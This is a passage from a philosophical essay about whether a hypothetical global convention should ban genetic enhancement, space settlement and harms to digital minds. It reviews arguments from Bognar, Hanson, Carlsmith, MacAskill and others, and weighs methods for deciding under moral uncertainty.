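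One reply is that nobody consents to the genes they get by chance either. Habermas could answer that genes left to chance don't reflect anyone's plans for the child. The reply is more convincing for a stronger immune system, which helps with almost any plan, than for perfect pitch in a child whose parents want a violinist.

Sandel, who criticized Rawls's neutrality, also argues against enhancement in *The Case Against Perfection*. He argues that parents who try to control their children's traits lose the ability to appreciate children as gifts. He also fears that enhancement would weaken solidarity. People who see their talents as luck have a reason to share the rewards with those who were less lucky, and they may lose that reason if they come to see talent as an achievement.

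Bostrom had already answered a similar worry, that parents would come to see their children as products. He pointed to children conceived through in vitro fertilization, whose parents seem to love them as much as other parents do. That is useful evidence, though most of those parents wanted a healthy child rather than an exceptional one. The evidence also doesn't address solidarity. If successful people stopped supporting public health insurance, families who had refused every enhancement would lose it too.

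The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, so altering that nature could undermine them. Bostrom (2005) takes the opposite side in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, and would normally let parents choose enhancements for their children. Responding to fears like Fukuyama's, the philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued that moral status depends on passing a threshold, such as being able to reason and answer for one's actions. People already differ greatly in intelligence without having different basic rights, and a much cleverer person would only have passed the same threshold. I find this convincing as an account of what the enhanced would be entitled to, but it doesn't guarantee that they would treat everyone else as equals.

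### The pressure to join in

Even if enhancement wrongs no child, people who abstain from it may be worse off. In *Enhancement and Equality*, Bognar (2012) gives the example of a treatment that makes children grow up taller than average. Tall people tend to earn more, but height is an advantage only if other people are shorter, which makes it what economists call a *positional good*.

In Bognar's simplified example, two couples decide whether to use the treatment. Each cell lists the first couple's payoff, then the second couple's. Higher numbers are better.

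| | Second couple refrains | Second couple enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **First couple refrains** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **First couple enhances** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the second couple refrains, the first couple gets 2 by enhancing or 1 by refraining. If the second couple enhances, the first gets 0 by enhancing or −1 by refraining. Enhancing is better either way, and the second couple is in the same position, so both enhance. Each couple ends up with 0, having paid for a treatment that gives neither child an advantage, when both would have had 1 if neither had enhanced. This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Bognar notes that the most straightforward way out is a ban.

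If everyone had these payoffs, however, every delegate would accept the ban, and the uncontested-only rule would put it on the list. The rule fails when some people want the treatment for its own sake. Suppose the numbers are amounts (Bognar uses them only as rankings) and the second couple values height in itself, which adds 2 to its payoff whenever it enhances. It now gets 2 if both couples enhance and 1 if neither does, so its delegate vetoes the ban. Without a ban, it will enhance whatever the first couple does. The first couple then gets 0 if it also enhances and −1 if it doesn't, whereas a ban would have given it 1.

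A religious objection makes the first couple worse off. If enhancing would violate their beliefs and so lose them 3 points, they will refrain and get −1, 2 points less than they would have had under the ban. A couple without the objection would lose only 1 point. Permission therefore harms conscientious objectors the most, even though the permissive default is supposed to leave them free to follow their consciences.

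Health differs from height because someone who resists disease benefits whether or not other people do. A family that declines a genetic protection against cancer does not get sicker when its neighbors accept it. Bognar expects longer lives to increase the population and put more pressure on health care, but that competition is much weaker. The opt-out reply therefore works fairly well for health enhancements but poorly for height enhancements.

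Many traits are somewhere in between. Higher intelligence helps people compete for limited university places, but it also helps them cure diseases and run better governments. Buchanan compares some enhancements to literacy, which becomes more useful as other people acquire it. Being unable to read was less of a disadvantage in the year 1000 than it is today, but few people would want to ban reading for that reason.

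Defenders of enhancement also point out that rich parents already buy advantages through private schools and extra lessons, and ask why a society that permits this should ban a genetic route to the same result. Bognar agrees that the difference between genes and schooling is morally arbitrary, but thinks a society worried about inequality could still restrict whichever methods make it worse.

Bognar has historical reasons for worrying about inequality. Before the eighteenth century, European rulers lived about as long as their subjects. Then the rich gained access to oranges against scurvy, Peruvian bark against malaria, and inoculation against smallpox. By the early 1800s, members of the English royal family lived 12.5 years longer than the general population. The benefits took almost two hundred years to noticeably improve everyone's health. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, another defender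 of enhancement, replies that genetic technology need not increase inequality if people use it responsibly. Bognar answers that the gap will shrink only if treatments spread faster than new ones appear, which he considers unlikely.

Enhancing once might not be enough to keep up. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, describes an "enhanced rat race" in which treatments improve so quickly that each group of enhanced people loses out to the next. People might be obsolete by their early twenties, in which case parents who had overcome their objections for the sake of their child's career would have given the child only a few years of advantage.

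Bostrom would promote enhancements that are good in themselves and discourage those that only improve someone's rank. Governments could do this with taxes and subsidies instead of bans, but a country that taxed a treatment might fall behind one that didn't, and parents could travel to avoid the tax. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that a national ban on enhancement would fail because people would go abroad for it. A global enforcer's ban would apply everywhere, so Singer's point favors a worldwide ban over a national one, if there is to be a ban at all.

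### First arrival in space

In space, the main danger for people who abstain is that others will take everything while they wait. Nearly all the stars would still be there if everyone waited a thousand years, but a society that waited alone might find that someone else already owned them. So each society might launch early even if all would rather wait, much like the couples in Bognar's example.

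This would matter little if hardly anyone could reach other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate in *Eternity in six hours* that sending self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy would take only about six hours of the sun's total energy output. Each probe would carry a machine that could weigh as little as 30 grams and would use local materials to build factories and more probes on arrival. The energy required is still more than ten billion years' worth of humanity's present use, so nobody could attempt the project without first building enormous solar collectors in space, which would be hard to hide from an enforcer.

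Space expansion would not need human volunteers. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that AI, robotics and mining in space make it plausible that interstellar expansion need not be "a heroic biological migration". Objectors therefore can't count on most people preferring to stay home, because one determined group with enough machines could carry out the expansion.

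In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies could be settled, each with around 100 billion stars. Since nothing travels faster than light, others might be unable to catch the first settlers. They add that the first settlers might come to dominate without ever making anyone else worse off in absolute terms. A rule against harming people might therefore never apply.

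It is more controversial whether objectors have lost something they had a claim to. On Rawls's default of equal shares, the settlers have taken more than their share, but on a "finders keepers" view, people who stayed home have no grounds for complaint. Dividing the territory in advance could satisfy objectors who want a fair share, but not those who think humanity should leave other worlds untouched.

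First settlers might also keep their gains permanently. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that a star system would be easier to defend than to conquer. Defenders could see an attack coming years ahead, surround themselves with dust that would destroy fast-moving ships, or threaten to ruin whatever the attacker wanted. This defensive advantage would protect objectors at home, but also everything that others had already seized.

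### Why the fastest settlers might win

The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) gives objectors reason to doubt that settlers would slow down once they had plenty of room. It models a wave of colonies in which whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Each colony grows, launches probes toward new stars and leaves some settlers behind.

Let *N* be the number of probes that a colony launches, and *A* the average number it must launch for one to survive the trip. Each colony then founds *N/A* new colonies on average, if none of the destinations are already occupied. If it launches 1,000 probes and one in 100 survives, it founds ten. A rival could launch sooner, after building only 100 probes, and still found one. Its line would have fewer colonies but would gradually pull ahead and reach the unclaimed stars first. Any group at the front that founds more than one colony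 each time could be overtaken in the same way by descendants that launch fewer probes sooner. In Hanson's model, this continues until *N/A* falls to 1 at the leading edge.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) describes frontier settlers who have nothing to spare for art, comfort or nature reserves. Those who stop to enjoy a star fall behind, even if most settlers would prefer to stop. This conclusion depends on colonists having varied values, being free to act on them, and racing for long enough that selection determines who leads. It also requires that nobody enforce property rights over unclaimed stars. Hanson made only a tentative forecast, giving at least a 5 percent chance that a similar set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants.

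Forethought's proposal to put an enforcer on every probe could change the outcome by settling property rights before anyone arrived. The enforcers would have to be there from the start. Hanson argues that while the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced pursuers could overtake a group that broke the rules. Once growth and invention slow, threats and rewards from the center might not work on a group with a long lead. There may be time to prepare, because in some versions of Hanson's earlier model, colonists do better if they wait to leave until growth at home has slowed.

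### Could better values keep up?

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether people who care about things like beauty, leisure and preventing suffering could hold their own in such a race. He separates two problems that people often confuse. In an ordinary arms race, everyone would be better off slowing down, so they have a reason to make a deal. A deal is much harder with someone who *likes* the race. Carlsmith calls such rivals "locusts" because they want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

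Optimists usually answer with what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the "strategy-stealing assumption", that good people can do whatever their rivals do, just as fast, and use the resources for better purposes at the end. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures give this some support. They calculate that a gram of diamond could in theory store about all the world's data and the minds of everyone in Britain. Instructions to build a pleasant society after arrival would therefore add almost nothing to a probe's weight.

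But objectors can't opt out of expansion by stealing the strategy, because they would have to expand as fast as anyone else and decide only later how to use what they gained. This doesn't help a tradition that considers expansion itself wrong. Carlsmith lists other reasons copying might fail: good people may refuse to lie or exploit others, they may have fragile humans to protect, and stopping to reflect takes time.

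How much this matters depends partly on whether defense beats attack in space. One commenter on the transcript of Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that it does, and estimates that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is wary of confidence about space warfare. He also admits that a locust world might not be worthless, because locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with intelligence.

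Even so, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least where locusts are concerned. He considers banning their creation and restricting space settlement, reproduction or military power, though he finds these measures frightening because they could produce tyranny or stagnation. A ban on creating locusts might win wide support, but locusts could emerge without anyone intending to create them. In Hanson's model, ordinary settlers come to behave much like locusts because slower settlers fall behind. The convention might therefore need the broader, more contested bans to prevent this.

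### The people who stay behind

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling the solar system would endanger people who never leave Earth. *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Milligan 2024) identifies four main worries in the book. Weapons in space could make nuclear war more likely. Building and running everything in space could push humanity toward an authoritarian world state. Technology for deflecting asteroids could also be used to aim them at cities. A colony on Mars might eventually fight a devastating war with Earth. Deudney wants humanity to give up colonization for at least several centuries, though he accepts that it must leave Earth in the very long run.

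Milligan sees space as a "normal domain" where familiar problems will appear in new forms, not as a likely source of utopia or catastrophe. He expects the benefits of expansion to outweigh the harms. For instance, studying ice on Mars could help scientists understand climate change on Earth. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to another skeptic, Phil Torres, warns that arguments like his could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

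An enforcer would weaken much of Deudney's case. Hardly any tradition would defend throwing asteroids at Earth, so the delegates could ban it even under the uncontested-only rule. The enforcer could then stop attacks without stopping settlement, but only if it can act wherever settlers go. Deudney notes that once people live on other worlds, a world government on Earth becomes one government among many, and an enforcer confined to Earth would have the same problem. The delegates might have to ban launching settlements without an enforcer on board, and settlers who wanted to escape all government would contest that ban.

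### Gaining ground without persuading anyone

Objectors could also keep their own way of life and still lose influence. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe "asymmetric growth", in which people who hold certain values grow in number or wealth faster than others. Those values can come to dominate without persuasion or coercion.

Saving is their main example. As an illustration, suppose a patient group starts with 10 percent of the world's wealth and earns 3 percent a year after spending, while everyone else's wealth grows by 2 percent. The patient group would have half of all wealth after about 225 years and 90 percent after about 450, even if nobody changed their mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that altruists might gain this way, since they have reasons to save for other people's future. But they caution that patient people can also be selfish or mistaken, and that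 the most important decisions may come too soon for slow growth to matter.

They do not claim that *permissive* values grow faster, and patience is different from permissiveness. A patient tradition might want to ban space settlement for a thousand years, while a permissive one might spend all its money right away. The Amish reject many technologies, yet their population roughly doubles every twenty years because they have large families and most of their children stay Amish.

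The argument that permissive values gain an advantage has to rest on the particular acts in dispute. A tradition that forbids its members to copy minds, enhance their children or settle other stars gives up three possible ways of growing. Copying minds could increase a population much faster than even the largest Amish families do, and the first settlers of a galaxy could gain resources that no amount of saving on Earth would match. Many members of groups that grew in these ways would have a stake in keeping them legal. But only people who use the permission gain the advantage, so a libertarian who would allow everything but stays on Earth and has two children gains nothing from it.

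### Who would revise the list?

Under the uncontested-only rule, adding a ban later would require the consent of people who had built their lives around the act it would prohibit. The settlers of ten thousand star systems would be unlikely to accept a ban on settlement. Meanwhile, the objectors' share of the population might shrink until their tradition no longer counted as major and they lost their own veto, which might have been protecting a ban already on the list.

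Majority voting would not necessarily help objectors. If votes followed wealth, the patient group in the example above would hold more than two-thirds of the votes after about 300 years and could rewrite a list that required that majority for changes. If votes followed population, the groups that multiplied fastest would have the same power. Giving each tradition one vote would slow this down, unless the growing groups split into separate traditions to gain votes.

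Bargaining would also become harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the result of a negotiation depends on each side's power. A tradition that needs allies today might accept limits on expansion in return for something else. Once it holds most of the galaxy, it may be able to get what it wants without giving anything up.

MacAskill warns that even a world that commits only to minimal moral norms could slide into a much more thorough lock-in. In his example, leaders who can hold power for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty. The winners under a permissive list could extend their control in the same way without breaking its rules.

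A ban can entrench itself too. If the enforcer kept everyone unenhanced, only unenhanced people would decide whether to lift the ban, and they might fear what enhanced people would do to them. If they lifted it after a century, doctors could still use the same treatments, whereas nobody could restore a galaxy that settlers had burned for fuel. But the delay would also do irreversible harm, because people would die in the meantime of diseases that genetic treatment could have prevented. Bostrom argues that because of such losses, anyone who proposes even a temporary ban on human genetic modification has a heavy burden of proof.

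## Does moral uncertainty favor adding contested bans?

So far, the convention's delegates have all been sure of their values. But a delegate might believe that her own tradition is probably right about digital minds or space settlement and still give her opponents some chance of being right. This is *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct rather than about facts. It might give her a reason to support a ban that she thinks is probably a mistake.

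### Probability and stakes

The simplest policy for someone who is morally uncertain is to act on the moral view she finds most likely, a rule called "my favorite theory". Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, test it on a woman who is 51 percent confident that abortion is permissible but thinks that, if it is wrong, it is about as bad as murder. The rule permits her to have an abortion. Barry and Tomlin find this highly implausible, because people would not ordinarily do something with a 49 percent, or even a 20 percent, chance of being that wrong.

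The rule's answer also depends on how people count theories. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine someone with 90 percent confidence in utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible, and 10 percent in egoism. If she splits her 90 percent equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9 percent and egoism becomes her favorite theory.

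Choosing the option that is most likely to be permissible solves this problem but ignores how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is ordering dinner. She gives 40 percent credence (degree of confidence) to the view that only human welfare matters, which favors the pork pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30 percent to a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10 percent to one that counts all animals, and 20 percent to an absolute rule against eating pork. The view she finds most likely recommends the pie, though she is 60 percent confident that ordering it is wrong. The option most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams, at 50 percent. But if only human welfare matters, ordering the lentil curry would mean giving up only a little pleasure, and on the other views it avoids every serious wrong. A method that considers stakes would plausibly recommend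 the curry.

The most popular method of this kind is to maximize *expected choiceworthiness*. For each option, Kira would multiply its value on each moral view by her credence in that view and add up the results. She would then pick the option with the highest total. People reason in the same way when they insure a house that will probably never burn down.

Now suppose a delegate is deciding whether to support a ban on some act. In the first case below, she is 95 percent confident that the act is mildly good and gives 5 percent to a view on which it is a catastrophe. In the second, she moves 5 percentage points to a view on which the act is as good as the other view considers it bad. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

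| View of the act | Value of allowing it | Credence, case 1 | Credence, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | −1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Mildly good | +10 | 95% | 90% |
| Enormously good | +1,000 | 0% | 5% |
| **Expected harm of allowing it** | | **50** | **50** |
| **Expected benefit of allowing it** | | **9.5** | **59** |

In the first case the ban wins, 50 to 9.5, even though she is 95 percent confident that it would be a mistake. With these stakes, the ban wins whenever her credence in the catastrophe is above about 1 percent. In the second case permission wins, 59 to 50, and it does so whenever her credence in the enormously good view is above about 4.1 percent. A delegate who considers the catastrophe one tradition fears but not the great good another hopes for can therefore easily support the wrong side.

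Some views do treat a ban as a catastrophe. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for at least 100 trillion human lives. For a utilitarian who counts those possible lives, a permanent ban on settlement would be one of the worst things that could happen. But Bostrom put safety ahead of speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. On this view, a temporary ban that made survival more likely could be well worth the delay.

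In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar result for every view on which value grows roughly in proportion to resources. On such views, a future achieves most of its potential only if people harness almost all the reachable resources and put them to a very specific use. In one illustration, a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its glaring flaws and with plenty of what people now want, is worth only 0.0001 of the best feasible future. On these views, a ban that kept civilization around one star would therefore lose almost all the potential value, even if life there were pleasant.

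Delegates who worry most about suffering might object to treating +1,000 and −1,000 as equally important. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get roughly four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. Multiplying the catastrophe in the table by four would raise the expected harm to 200, and the ban would win the second case too. MacAskill does not take this as a general argument for caution, because he expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones. He suspects that working to create good outcomes is usually the higher priority.

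### A presumption with exceptions

Barrett and Schmidt (2024) ask in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* whether this kind of reasoning supports public justification, the unanimity test for laws that Gaus and Lister debated.

A government can err by enforcing a law it shouldn't or by failing to enforce one it should. Barrett and Schmidt find hints in Rawls and Gaus of an argument based only on avoiding the first mistake. Suppose that for every possible law, at least one reasonable person judges correctly whether it is justified. Then a government that drops every law that any reasonable person objects to will never enforce an unjustified one. But it will also drop many good laws. The argument includes no reason to think that losing good laws matters less than enforcing unjustified ones, and it doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be.

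They offer four considerations that do more to justify the asymmetry:

- *Objections are evidence.* If a reasonable person rejects a law, there is a significant chance that they are right.
- *The theory of public justification might be correct.* Enforcing a law that some people cannot accept may be disrespectful, or may damage trust and stability. Some plausible moral theories value public justification and others are indifferent to it, but none treats it as bad in itself, so an uncertain government should give it some weight.
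- *There may be a presumption against coercion.* Many plausible theories include one, and none includes a presumption in favor of coercion. Many also hold that wrongful acts are worse than wrongful omissions, and none holds the reverse.
- *The test can be easy to pass.* On many versions, including Gaus's, a law need only be better than nothing. Few good laws then fail, and a law that does fail is one that somebody considers very bad.

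Barrett and Schmidt doubt that the other three are enough without the easy test, unless someone is already highly confident in public justification or in a presumption against coercion. This is a problem for the uncontested-only rule. The convention's delegates reject any ban even one point stricter than their ideal, so their vetoes are much weaker signs of danger.

Even with an easy test, public justification would be a risky policy if it often blocked laws that prevent disasters. Barrett and Schmidt first suggest this should be rare, because reasonable people tend to recognize disasters. For example, no reasonable person rejects the laws needed to prevent widespread killing.

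Their counterexample is a tax on meat. Suppose you are confident that animal suffering matters and that the tax would prevent a huge amount of it, and you think the tax would do relatively little moral harm if you were wrong. Some reasonable people still reject it because they believe animals have no moral status and find the tax unbearably moralizing. Making the test easier to pass might allow this tax, but it would still block some laws worth having. As proposed protections for animals became stricter, these people would eventually reject one even under the easier test, while its expected benefits were still enormous.

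The same problem arises wherever people disagree about whether a group matters at all, as they do about animals, foreigners and people in the far future. These groups are very large, so even a small credence that they matter can outweigh a strong objection. Barrett and Schmidt argue that someone with only 5 percent credence that factory farming is wrong should still find it disastrous in expectation, because it kills more than 100 billion animals a year.

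Barrett and Schmidt decline to save the policy by calling people unreasonable if they deny that animals matter, since many ordinary people and some serious philosophers hold that view. They also decline to require that reasonable people weigh stakes when they are uncertain, because the "public" would then consist mainly of academic philosophers. They conclude that public justification matters a great deal, but that a government may override it when the moral stakes are high. It should carry more weight when more people object and when their objections are stronger.

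This conclusion helps both sides at the convention. Opponents of contested bans get a presumption in their favor. Barrett and Schmidt add that a government should give more weight to objections from people who live under its laws than to those from outsiders. Everyone would live under a global list, so the convention could not discount anyone's objection on that ground. Supporters of bans get an exception that seems to fit digital minds well, because people disagree about whether those minds matter morally and there could be trillions of them.

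The exception is easier to apply to some bans than to others. A ban on tormenting digital minds resembles the meat tax, since owners would lose relatively little if the minds turned out to feel nothing, although everyone would have to accept inspections. But a permanent ban on *creating* digital minds would, on some views, prevent an astronomical number of good lives. *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson, 2014) makes a related point about ordinary legislation. A person who gives up meat may be making a morally safe choice, but a legislator who bans meat takes a serious moral risk by interfering with other people's liberty, perhaps without sufficient reason.

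Someone also has to decide whose uncertainty counts. Barrett and Schmidt mention three possibilities: each individual's own credences, the range of credences that would be rational, or the combined credences of a whole society. Individual credences will not settle the matter at a convention where delegates' credences differ. Rational credences might, but a delegate who is certain that digital minds don't matter morally is unlikely to accept that the minimum rational credence is 5 percent.

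### How large is a catastrophe?

Expected choiceworthiness works only if a point means the same thing on every view. Suppose the delegate in the first case chose the wrong scale and should have scored the catastrophe at −100 instead of −1,000. The expected harm would fall from 50 to 5, and permission would win, 9.5 to 5. Her credences and each view's ranking of the options would stay the same. Only the exchange rate between the views would change, and most moral theories do not specify one.

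In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli argues that people often have an exchange rate between moral views in mind. He imagines a student who learns how factory farms work and begins to suspect that they are as bad as similar cruelty to humans. She concludes that factory farming might be terrible, not that cruelty to humans might be trivial. Cruelty to humans is therefore equally bad on her old and new views, which gives the two views a common scale.

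A delegate who comes to suspect that deleting a digital mind is like killing a person could also use that scale. A shared scale is harder to find for someone torn between a religious objection to remaking human nature and a utilitarian hope for trillions of new lives.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much can depend on the choice of scale. They compare a safety-focused option, which very probably leads to a common-sense utopia, with an upside-focused option, which has a much better chance of a near-best future but also risks extinction and dystopia. The person choosing gives equal credence to three versions of utilitarianism. The first sets no limit on how good or bad the world can be, the second sets both an upper and a lower limit, and the third sets only an upper limit. The table gives a near-best future the same value as the best feasible future, and a dystopia the same value as the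 worst.

| Outcome | Chance, safety-focused | Chance, upside-focused | Value with no limits | Value with ceiling and floor | Value with ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | 5% | 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The easiest method assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views, and averages the last three columns as they stand. The safety-focused option then scores about 0.53 and the upside-focused option about −333. On the ceiling-only view, a 10 percent chance of dystopia is so bad that extinction would be better than the upside-focused option.

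Another method compares the views in pairs. Every additional bad counts in full on both the no-limits view and the ceiling-only view, so the dystopia should have the same value on both, −10,000. On the no-limits view, the best future is as good as the dystopia is bad, so its value rises to +10,000. Good futures have the same value on both views with a ceiling, so those numbers don't change. The upside-focused option now wins by about 1,667 to 167.

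The remaining method, variance normalization, rescales each view's values so that every view has the same spread of values over a fixed range of possible outcomes. This prevents any view from having higher stakes than another in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that this method makes the two options almost equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

A delegate deciding on a permanent ban on space settlement would face a choice similar to the one between these two options, although neither is a prohibition list. By supporting the ban, she would give up most of the chance of a near-best future to avoid some of the worst ones. To decide, she would need a method of comparison as well as her credences and forecasts.

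MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to reject the easiest method, which fixes the value of the best future at 1. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe within humanity's potential reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. This made the best future far better on the no-limits view. Someone using the easiest method would have had to shrink the value of everything else on that view's scale, giving the view less than a billionth of its previous weight in ordinary decisions. It would be absurd for a view on which size matters to become almost irrelevant because the universe turned out to be bigger.

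They think the other two methods are more plausible, and under both, the no-limits view tends to matter most when every option is better than extinction. This strengthens the case against permanent bans on expansion. It gives less support to allowing the creation of digital minds without protection, because the result could be worse than extinction.

Delegates might also be uncertain about which method to use, and then about how to handle that uncertainty. Sepielli accepts that this could go on forever and sometimes end in a leap of faith. He expects different methods to converge often on the same action, or at least to rule out the same bad ones, but they do not converge in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example.

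### Bargaining without a common scale

Some philosophers avoid these comparisons by treating a person's moral theories as if they were parties to a negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool for predicting or recommending a fair deal. It starts from a "disagreement point", which represents what each party gets if the talks fail. With two theories, the score of an option is

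(*u₁* − *d₁*)^*p₁* × (*u₂* − *d₂*)^*p₂*,

where *u* is the option's value on each theory, *d* is the value of disagreement and *p* is the person's credence. The option with the highest score wins. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a thousand would multiply every option's score by the same amount, so it would not change the winner. The person therefore never has to compare the theories' units.

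One of their examples has two extreme options and a compromise that both theories rate nearly as highly as their favorite. Suppose the extremes are a ban, worth 1 on a restrictive theory and 0 on a permissive one, and full permission, worth 0 and 1 respectively. If the compromise is worth 0.7 on both theories and disagreement is worth 0, the compromise wins whenever the credence in each theory is between 30 and 70 percent.

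However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that it is unclear where the disagreement point should be, since nothing in particular happens when bargaining between two theories in one person's head fails. A convention with a permissive default does have a disagreement point, full permission, which is worth 0 on the restrictive theory and 1 on the permissive one. No deal can improve on 1 for the permissive theory, so full permission wins even if the delegate has 99 percent credence in the restrictive theory. If the default were a ban, the ban would win for the same reason. Bargaining avoids the problem of comparing stakes, but its result still depends on the default.

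The outcome of bargaining can also be unaffected by the stakes. Suppose the only options are to ban or permit an act, and each theory rates a failure to agree as equal to its less favored option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the bargaining solution is then a lottery weighted by credence. The delegate in the first case would ban the act with 5 percent probability, whether the possible catastrophe was worth −1,000 or −1,000,000. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior overall to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut.

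Newberry and Ord restore a role for stakes by letting representatives of moral theories trade across several decisions. They develop Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, in which each theory has representatives in proportion to the person's credence in it. The representatives negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A minority always has some chance of winning, so the majority has a reason to bargain with it.

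In the delegate's first case, five of 100 representatives regard the act as a catastrophe, while the other 95 consider it only mildly good. The five could trade their votes on other questions for votes for a ban, and they might well succeed because the 95 care very little about what they would be giving up. In the second case, another five representatives care just as much about keeping the act legal and could offer trades of their own.

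Unlike the convention, the moral parliament gives no theory a veto and allots seats by a theory's plausibility rather than its number of followers. The lottery is harder to recommend for a real prohibition list. People can accept an unlucky draw if many more votes will follow, but a single draw that allowed an irreversible act could be final.

### Should anyone hedge?

All these methods assume that people should let their moral doubts affect what they do. Philosophers call this moral hedging, and Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that it is mistaken. If people ought to act on their own moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it and does not deserve blame for doing so. Harman considers a member of the Mafia who sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people. She thinks that knowing he is killing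 innocent people is enough to make him blameworthy.

In another of Harman's cases, Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to conservative speeches, he gives 10 percent credence to the view that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the wrong is grave enough on that view, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would require him to break his promise. Harman thinks he plainly should teach her. On her account, what people should do depends on what they believe about the facts and on which moral view is true, but usually not on their moral beliefs.

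Sepielli agrees that strong confidence alone should not excuse anyone, and replies that the relevant probabilities depend on how well-grounded a moral belief is, not how strongly someone holds it. He could therefore say that Bob has no good reason to give the speeches 10 percent credence. Sepielli also answers Harman directly in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017).

This is a good reply for an individual, but at the convention the delegates would have to decide which traditions' fears are well-grounded, and a delegate whose fears they dismissed could accuse them of taking sides.

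Weatherson's objection is about motives. He compares Carla, who is baking a cake and has an unmarked bottle that might contain syrup or arsenic, with Martha, who has studied the ethics of eating meat and concluded, correctly in the example, that it is permissible. Carla should not use the bottle, but Weatherson thinks Martha may order the steak even though she is not completely certain. Carla doesn't know whether she would be poisoning people, while Martha knows what happened to the cow and is unsure only whether it matters morally.

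If Martha chose tofu to be safe, her motive would be a desire to do the right thing, whatever that is. She wouldn't be doing it for the cow's sake, since she doesn't believe that its interests outweigh her dinner. Weatherson, borrowing a term from the philosopher Michael Smith, calls this motive "moral fetishism". He thinks a good person saves a drowning child because the child is valuable, not because rescuing children is right.

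In *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, Hicks accepts for the sake of argument that an act deserves moral credit only if the person responds to the right reasons. But she replies that people who do not know what is right have different reasons from people who do. She adds that a concern to do the right thing can be an appropriate response to those reasons, so hedging can deserve credit. Her reply seems more convincing in the delegates' case than in Martha's, because people who make rules for everyone have a particular duty to consider that they might be wrong.

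Harman and Weatherson object to hedging about morality, but not about facts. Harman gives the example of a police officer at a shooting range who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. The officer should not fire, even though she had promised to practice. Whether a particular program can feel pain is a similar question of fact, so a delegate who already believes that pain matters wherever it occurs could support a ban on tormenting digital minds without hedging about morality.

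Disputes about enhancement and expansion are more often about values. People can agree on what a genetic treatment does and still disagree about whether choosing a child's genes wrongs the child. They can also agree on how many people could live in space but disagree about whether it matters if those people never exist. If Harman and Weatherson are right, a small credence in a tradition's moral objections is no reason to ban enhancement or expansion, nor is a small credence in the values behind *Astronomical Waste* a reason to allow them.

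## What goes wrong if one tradition can demand a ban?

Delegates who think that high stakes can outweigh low probabilities might propose that the enforcer ban any act that a major tradition believes would be catastrophic to allow. This rule demands more of an objector than the single-objector rule, under which dislike is enough. A tradition that foresees mass suffering among digital minds could prevent it without persuading anyone else. But the rule would have to apply to every tradition's fears, including fears about acts that most other delegates consider harmless or even valuable.

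### How the list would grow

Major traditions have condemned many ordinary acts in the gravest terms. In *Summa Theologica*, his thirteenth-century guide to Christian doctrine, Thomas Aquinas took apostasy, or abandoning the faith, seriously enough to ask whether subjects still owed allegiance to an apostate prince. In the article *Whether the sin of blasphemy is the greatest sin*, he concluded that a blasphemer sins more gravely than a murderer.

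In *Casti Connubii* (1930), Pope Pius XI called contraception a "horrible crime" and made no exception for extreme poverty or danger to the mother's life. The Vatican's *Dignitas Personae* (2008) describes experiments on human embryos as "a crime against their dignity". It also rejects, in the current state of research, any genetic treatment that a patient's children would inherit.

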